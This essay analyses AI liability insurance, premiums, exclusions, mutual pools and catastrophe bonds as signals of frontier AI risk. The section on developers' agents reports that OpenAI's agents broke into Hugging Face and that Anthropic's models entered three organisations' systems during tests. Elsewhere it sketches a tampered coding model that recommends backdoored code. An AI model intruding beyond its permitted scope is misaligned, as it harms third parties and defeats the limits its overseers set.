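Unlike liability insurance, Munich Re's product pays when a model performs worse than its seller guaranteed, and nobody has to prove negligence. Suppose a software company guarantees a bank that its model will detect 95% of fraudulent payments, and the model detects only 90%. The company owes the bank the compensation it promised, and Munich Re covers that cost. The insurer can test the model beforehand and measure its performance afterwards, which probably explains why this cover appeared years before the others.

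Liability for AI errors is harder to price. Before offering cover, Armilla tests a customer's models for weaknesses and reviews how the customer manages risk, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It won't cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, where a wrong answer could kill someone. According to Bloomberg Law's contributors, some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Anthropic, a leading developer, concedes that developers can't fully control any given output of such systems, so an insurer that enforced the black-box exclusion strictly could refuse many claims involving large language models.

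These insurers do not appear to publish their prices. Trout's range of 6 to 10% of the limit was for larger policies. Deloitte expects worldwide premiums for AI insurance to reach as much as $4.8 billion by 2032, about a third of what insurers recently collected for cyber cover. Michael von Gablenz, who has a commercial interest as Munich Re's head of AI insurance, thinks the market could eventually outgrow cyber insurance.

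None of these policies would cover more than a tiny part of the losses from a catastrophe caused by a frontier developer. A $50 million limit is 0.05% of a $100 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

Insurers could lose more in total than these limits suggest. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that affected many customers at once. If 1,000 businesses used the same faulty model and each collected $25 million, insurers would owe $25 billion, far more than a year of cyber premiums worldwide.

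### What the leading developers hold

Brokers told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies carry the usual business policies, including general liability and cyber insurance. The most specific public figure for AI cover is from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disputed the amount, and Aon would not comment. The insurers, exclusions and premium are undisclosed. Without the premium, we can't calculate a rate on line.

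OpenAI has also considered setting aside investors' money for claims, or creating a "captive", an insurance company that it would own, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. A captive can make reinsurance easier to buy, but OpenAI would still bear any risk that the captive didn't reinsure.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had used pirated copies of their books for training, and its insurance did not cover the full amount. Abrams (2025) notes that directors' and officers' policies often exclude intellectual property disputes. How much Anthropic's other policies contributed is not public.

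In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. It warned in its prospectus that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It also said it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, as an expert on share offerings noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The claim about insurance capacity has more support, because Testudo and Aon also say that capacity is too small, though both would profit from selling more cover.

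*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made some promises to compensate others with no cap on the amount. Anthropic would have to pay anything above its insurance limits itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts its available funds at $131 billion, about 2,600 times the largest AI policy in the table.

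A $50 million policy therefore adds almost nothing to Anthropic's ability to pay claims. According to the Wall Street Journal, insurers sell such policies to the major developers partly to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and will accept some of it. That can be useful if the examination is thorough, but an insurer with only $50 million at stake has little financial reason to study losses of $50 billion.

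The accounts of the prospectus give no limits or premiums for Anthropic's own policies. Even less is public about the AI cover that Google, Meta and xAI hold.

### After the developers' agents broke into other companies

In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. These incidents were small compared with NotPetya, but they raised a question that insurers had not anticipated when they wrote their policies.

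If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company would normally claim on its own cyber policy, and its insurer might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. The developer would turn to its professional or cyber liability insurer, which could object that breaking into a computer is a deliberate act, which liability policies normally exclude. The developer would answer that none of its staff intended the break-in. It seems to have the better case, since these exclusions usually concern what the policyholder intended, but a court could take a harsher view if the developer had continued the tests after seeing earlier agents behave the same way.

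Insurers' public response has mostly been statements and plans. Verisk told the Wall Street Journal in October that it was considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents. Representatives of Zurich North America told CNBC that poor oversight of AI could lead to more exclusions. In its letter, Marsh opposed excluding AI but accepted that agents create "genuinely novel exposures" that brokers, insurers and clients must work out together. Some people in the industry want the US government to pay for losses above a certain size, as it does for terrorism.

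Insurers adopted the existing exclusions in response to the spread of generative AI and the lawsuits over it, not these incidents. ISO published its forms a year before the Hugging Face attack, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, proposed a way for insurers to enforce the voluntary safety agreement that leading developers signed in September. An insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives who ignored a safety problem that staff had reported internally. The threat could make executives more careful, but it could also discourage companies from putting safety problems in writing.

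No one has disclosed whether any insurance claims were made or paid for the July intrusions. Anthropic's prospectus reports rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, but the incidents may not be the reason, since a company preparing to go public usually needs more of this cover. Because policies renew yearly, some of those in force in July will not change until mid-2027.

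## What an early premium can say about frontier AI risk

Trout reports a price range of 6 to 10% of the limit for catastrophic AI cover, which is the closest thing to a market price. A few large specialist insurers might offer a leading developer a few hundred million dollars of cover at that price, but Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million.

The range is for a hypothetical policy under a law Trout imagines, which would require the leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes and bar insurers from excluding harms such as critical infrastructure failures and chemical or biological harm. For comparison, Trout puts typical premiums at 0.05 to 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance and 0.3 to 3% for technology companies' professional liability insurance.

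### From 8% of the limit to a yearly probability

At a premium of 8% of the limit, the middle of the range, a policy with a $300 million limit costs $24 million a year. An insurer that expects a loss ratio of 50% expects to pay $12 million of that in claims. If any loss would exhaust the limit, the implied probability of a loss is 4% a year ($12 million divided by $300 million), or one loss every 25 years on average. A 6% premium with a 40% loss ratio would imply 2.4% a year, and a 10% premium with a 60% loss ratio would imply 6%.

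A 50% loss ratio is normal for ordinary insurance, but sellers of cover for rare and poorly understood catastrophes usually want a much larger margin. One proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, described below, would pay investors five to seven times the expected loss. At that markup, the 8% premium implies a yearly probability of 1.1 to 1.6%. Trout does not report what loss ratio the insurers assumed, so the 4% estimate could be about three times too high even if they understood the danger perfectly.

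Competition often lowers early prices, but few insurers would compete to cover a catastrophe at a leading developer. The 6 to 10% range is therefore more likely to overstate expected claims than to understate them. It is also only a quotation, and nobody is known to have bought cover at that price.

### Harm that the premium leaves out

The 4% is the chance of an insurance payment, and several kinds of serious harm would lead to a small payment or none.

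An early premium does not reflect harm above the policy's limit. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year of an accident that exhausts the $300 million limit, and one in a hundred of those accidents would cost $1 trillion. The $1 trillion accidents would cost society $400 million a year on average, more than 30 times the $12 million in expected claims, but they would not change the premium. Larger policies would not solve this. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, even by combining several policies. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, causing damages that would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible policy.

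Liability insurance also pays nothing for harm that nobody is legally responsible for. According to The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms*, many legal scholars think victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect because AI decisions are opaque. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for some harms from interactions among many AI agents, since it would be hard to show which agent caused the damage. An insurer could therefore expect serious harm and still charge a low premium. Weil and Arnold (2025) tell California's policymakers that insurance without liability will not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause others.

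Exclusions further narrow the risk that premiums reflect. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The hypothetical law would forbid some of these exclusions, so the 8% should include a charge for the harms that insurers could no longer exclude. Premiums on policies sold in 2026 generally do not include that charge.

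Finally, insurers have no commercial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that after an existential catastrophe there would be few if any parties to hold accountable. Trout argues elsewhere that preventing smaller catastrophes should also reduce existential risk, to the extent that the two have common causes, but this provides no way to calculate the chance of extinction from a premium.

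A premium can understate the risk of catastrophe, because some catastrophes would not lead to an insurance payment. If only 30% of AI catastrophes did, a 4% chance of payment would mean a 13% chance of catastrophe. A premium can also overstate the risk, because insurers add an ambiguity loading when they are unsure of the odds. This loading could easily have doubled or tripled the nuclear premiums of 1981. We cannot assume that the two errors cancel out.

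### How far one price should move an estimate

Someone who already has an estimate of the risk can treat the premium as an imperfect measurement and move part of the way towards it. For small probabilities it is convenient to use base-10 logarithms, because the errors are usually multiples. On this scale 10% is −1, 1% is −2 and 0.1% is −3. If the errors follow a normal distribution:

new estimate = prior + weight × (signal − prior)

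weight = (prior's standard deviation)² ÷ [(prior's standard deviation)² + (signal's error)²]

Suppose the prior, the estimate before seeing the premium, is a 1% yearly chance of a loss that would exhaust the policy, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between 0.1% and 10%. The signal is the 4% chance implied by the premium, or about −1.4 on the same scale.

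With an error of 0.5, the signal has a weight of 0.8 (1 divided by 1.25). The new estimate is −2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or −1.52, which is about 3%. With an error of 1.5, the weight falls to 0.31 and the estimate rises only to about 1.5%.

| Error in the signal | Typical size of the error | Weight on the signal | New estimate | Two-thirds range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A factor of about 3 | 0.80 | 3.0% | 1.1% to 8.5% |
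| 1.5 | A factor of about 32 | 0.31 | 1.5% | 0.2% to 10% |

With an error of 1.5, the premium hardly narrows the range. The new estimates in the table are medians, but expected losses depend on the average probability, which is higher because the possible values extend further above the median than below it. With an error of 0.5, the average is about 5%.

The formula corrects for random error but not for bias. If we thought an ambiguity loading had tripled the premium, we should divide the signal by three before using it. The signal would then be 1.3%, and even with an error of 0.5 the new estimate would be only about 1.3%. The formula also assumes the signal is independent of the prior. If the insurers based their opinion on the same expert surveys we used for our prior, we would count those surveys twice.

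The prior and both errors are illustrative, and we cannot tell from the historical cases which error to use. In most of them, insurers made no identifiable charge for the hazard, so we have no premium to compare with what happened. Cyber insurers charged for theirs, and their claims cost per policy roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, an error of about 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. But that figure comes from thousands of ordinary claims and no catastrophe. The nuclear premiums covered rare accidents, but reactors later became safer, so we cannot judge from the later record how wrong the premiums were when insurers set them. Expensive mistakes are also easier to find than cheap ones, so the average error in the known cases would not be typical.

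### Capping a loss of unknown probability

The reinsurer Gen Re argued in August 2026 that insurers can control a loss through policy wording even when they cannot estimate its probability. Its example is an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit. The average premium is $15,000, so the insurer collects $150 million a year. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, which costs $250,000 on average. The insurer therefore expects $50 million in claims and can set its price from its own records.

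Suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with its model so that it recommends code with a hidden way in for attackers. No insurer has a record of such an event. If it hit all 4,000 at once, the insurer could owe $2 million to each, or $8 billion in total, which is 53 years of premiums. With a sublimit of $100,000 per policy for losses from shared software, the most it could owe is $400 million, or about 2.7 years of premiums, regardless of how likely the event is.

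To calculate this cap, the insurer has to know which customers rely on which suppliers. If all 10,000 depended on the tampered model, the insurer could owe $1 billion. That is still far less than $8 billion, and Gen Re's argument about the maximum loss is sound. But the insurer also needs the event's probability to price the capped cover. At a 1% yearly chance, the event would add $4 million to expected claims, and at 10% it would add $40 million, almost as much as all the ordinary incidents.

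The cap also depends on how courts interpret it. Asbestos policies had limits, but the continuous trigger let manufacturers collect under many years of policies, up to the limit of each. A court might similarly treat one tampered model as several events, each with its own sublimit. And the sublimit shifts up to $7.6 billion of the damage from the insurer to the customers without reducing the total.

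Refusing to insure a risk, like capping coverage, doesn't show how likely the insurer thinks a catastrophe is. One insurer might refuse because it thinks a catastrophe is likely. Another might think one very unlikely but refuse because a single loss would bankrupt it. A third might have no opinion about the probability. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) attributes insurers' caution to a lack of reliable data and a fear that the costs could be exceedingly high. Neither reason implies a particular probability.

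*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, emphasises a different problem. It reports that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and is under strain on five more. The most basic failure is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. If insurers are refusing cover mainly for that reason, better inspection could bring them back even if the danger stayed the same.

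Insurers can also estimate the size of a loss without estimating its probability. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying a yearly exercise in which the US Treasury gives terrorism insurers a detailed scenario and asks what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider. A similar exercise for AI could reveal accumulations of risk that insurers had not noticed, just as property insurers had not measured theirs before NotPetya. Carpenter and colleagues also expect it to draw attention away from the least plausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful, because insurers would mainly estimate what a scenario would cost if it happened, and an implausible scenario can be very expensive.

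### Whether insurers can price a developer's safety

An insurer could charge the right amount for developers as a group and still misprice each one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect this in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, predicting that AI insurers will set premiums mostly by a company's size and industry, as many cyber insurers do. These crude measures may keep insurers solvent, but a company that spends heavily on safety would pay about the same as a careless competitor of the same size, and so would have little financial reason to keep doing so.

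Much of Schwarcz and Wolff's argument in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* concerns data. Companies don't have to report most AI failures and have good reasons to hide them, so the known incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample. The technology also changes so fast that old incidents may be a poor guide to new ones. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to price crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent, but are much more doubtful about pricing the harm when AI agents transfer money to the wrong account or help someone make a weapon.

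Insurers also have trouble judging their customers' precautions. Cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. More thorough inspections cost money and annoy customers, who may move to a less demanding insurer. There is also little agreement on which AI safeguards work. Claims records may not settle this, because the lawyers insurers hire after an incident sometimes stop investigators from recording what went wrong, in case a plaintiff obtains the report.

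Simple checks might still be useful. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. If such controls are much more common among companies that avoided a breach, insurers could reduce losses by requiring the controls. But the 97% figure alone doesn't show that they are more common, because most of the other companies may have lacked them too.

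Trout replied directly in January 2026, arguing in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the shortage of loss data is less serious than it sounds. Every new risk lacks a history of losses, and an insurer can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it on purpose, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Trout concedes that rapid change is a difficulty, but notes that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire.

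Trout also argues that even crude prices can improve behaviour. If the price for the whole group was roughly right, premiums that rise with the scale of deployment would discourage reckless expansion, even if a developer that spent more on safety did not pay less.

That condition is hard to meet for frontier developers. Cyber insurers corrected their overall price after two years of heavy claims from thousands of customers. An insurer covering a handful of developers against catastrophes would probably have no claims to learn from until the first disaster. Testing can show that a model is easy to misuse, but not how often misuse will cause $300 million of damage. Trout's evidence that insurers price catastrophes well is again the nuclear estimate, which came from premiums set after Three Mile Island.

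### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. The leading developers would insure each other, pay premiums according to their activities and risks, and receive any surplus back. They could lend the mutual their engineers, who understand the systems far better than an ordinary insurer's staff. If the companies would not cooperate, the government could make ordinary insurers provide the cover jointly through a pool, at a higher price. Trout would also forbid developers to meet the requirement through captives, because a captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent company.

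This answers part of Schwarcz and Wolff's objection. A mutual would concentrate on a few risks, and a required policy would leave developers less free to choose the least demanding insurer. Each member would also have a financial reason to object if another was careless. But the members would be fierce competitors and might be unwilling to show each other their newest models. They might also find it convenient to agree on weak standards.

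A mutual with so few members would not spread the risk very well. Suppose five developers each have $2 billion of cover, the minimum Trout suggests, and each has a 4% yearly chance of a total loss. Expected claims are $400 million a year, or $80 million per developer. A single loss would use up five years of premiums at that level, and the chance of at least one loss in the first five years is 64% if the developers' accidents are independent. The mutual would need a lot of capital or reinsurance, or the right to bill its members after an accident. Trout accepts that pooling does not work very well for such risks, and bases the case for a mutual mostly on its incentive to prevent accidents.

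A mutual's premium would also be harder to convert into a probability than an ordinary insurer's, because a mutual can refund members or bill them extra, as with Nuclear Mutual. Trout's plan might therefore make developers safer but leave outsiders with less information about the danger.

### Catastrophe bonds

Another proposal would bypass insurers. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published by AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil (2026) suggest that developers sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass hurricane and earthquake losses to investors. Investors would place money in a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly coupon, much like a premium. If a specified AI catastrophe occurred, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards compensation. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026)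 propose a similar instrument for present-day AI systems, with yields that depend on a system's expected impact and how predictably it behaves.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year and would want four to six times that amount for bearing the risk:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The coupon is a little higher than the 6 to 10% that Trout reports, but it is not independent evidence of the risk, because Reti and Weil chose the 2% yearly chance of a total loss themselves. An observer who saw a 12% coupon and assumed a 50% loss ratio would infer a 6% chance, three times the figure they chose. Reti also runs a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Daniel Reti*, and could benefit if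 such a market developed.

The bonds would avoid some of insurers' past errors. Investors would put up the money before any catastrophe, so nobody would have to guess at reserves, and they could lose no more than they had put in. A court could not make them pay several years' limits for one loss. Investors could also trade the bonds, so the price would change as opinions of the danger changed, whereas an asbestos insurer could not reprice a policy it had already sold.

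The wording problem would remain. Reti and Weil discuss three possible triggers: a court award, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining control of resources without permission, or industry-wide AI losses above a set amount. Courts are accurate but slow, and slow-acting harm might appear only after the bond had ended. A measurable event allows faster payment, but it may not match the harm, and victims of an AI disaster that didn't meet the definition would get nothing from the bond. A reader of AI Frontiers objected that all three triggers require someone to decide what damage counts as caused by AI. This seems right, and insurers and businesses fought over the same kind of question after the pandemic closures.

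Reti and Weil would also adjust each developer's coupon using an independent safety index, which does not exist yet. Whoever produced it would face the difficulties that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, and might also have a conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that safety certifiers have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

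Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall just as investors lost money on catastrophe bonds. Investors would want extra payment for that, and an outsider could mistake the extra payment for a higher probability of disaster. If the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed, as Reti and Weil suggest, but investors might also distrust the trigger or already own too many AI shares.

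### How AI compares with the earlier cases

| Earlier case | How frontier AI is similar | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Liability law is unsettled, many industries use the product, and some harm may appear slowly | Insurers began excluding generative AI about three years after ChatGPT's release |
| NotPetya | One software fault could hit companies around the world, and most cover is silent | Insurers have already dealt with silent cyber cover once |
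| Ransomware under cyber policies | Attackers adapt, and policies renew every year | Accidents matter as well as attacks, and leading developers are few |
| Pandemic closures | Losses could arrive everywhere at once | Pandemics have a record going back centuries, while AI catastrophes have none |
| Nuclear accidents | There are few operators, and severe accidents would be rare | Testing is cheaper, but the technology changes much faster |
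| Terrorism | Past events say little about how often the worst ones will happen | A catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it |

AI could combine problems that earlier insurers mostly faced separately. In November 2025 seven families sued developers, alleging that chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. If courts accept such claims, insurers could face years of litigation over gradual harm, as they did with asbestos. The same models could also cause a sudden loss for thousands of businesses. Experience with gradual harm would not help an insurer much with sudden losses.

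Frontier AI changes so fast that any premium soon goes out of date. Trout published the 6 to 10% range in 2025. In April 2026, according to Carpenter and colleagues, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the threats posed by a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos. If an insurer had sold a one-year policy in January, the developer's systems would have changed considerably by the spring. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe started at 4% and doubled every twelve months, it would average about 5.8% over the first year and reach 32% after three years. The danger could also fall, as it did for American reactors after Three Mile Island. An insurer can change its price at each yearly renewal, but without claims it may not know whether to raise or lower it.

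The small number of developers also slows insurers' learning. Five AI developers would need 83 years to match the 416 reactor-years of experience that American nuclear insurers had to draw on by early 1981. If each developer had a 4% yearly chance of a catastrophic loss and their accidents were independent, the chance of ten years without a loss would be 13%, so ten such years would be fairly good evidence that 4% was too high. If instead a single flaw would cause losses at all five in the same year, the chance of ten years without a loss would be 66%, and such a record would be very weak evidence that 4% was too high.
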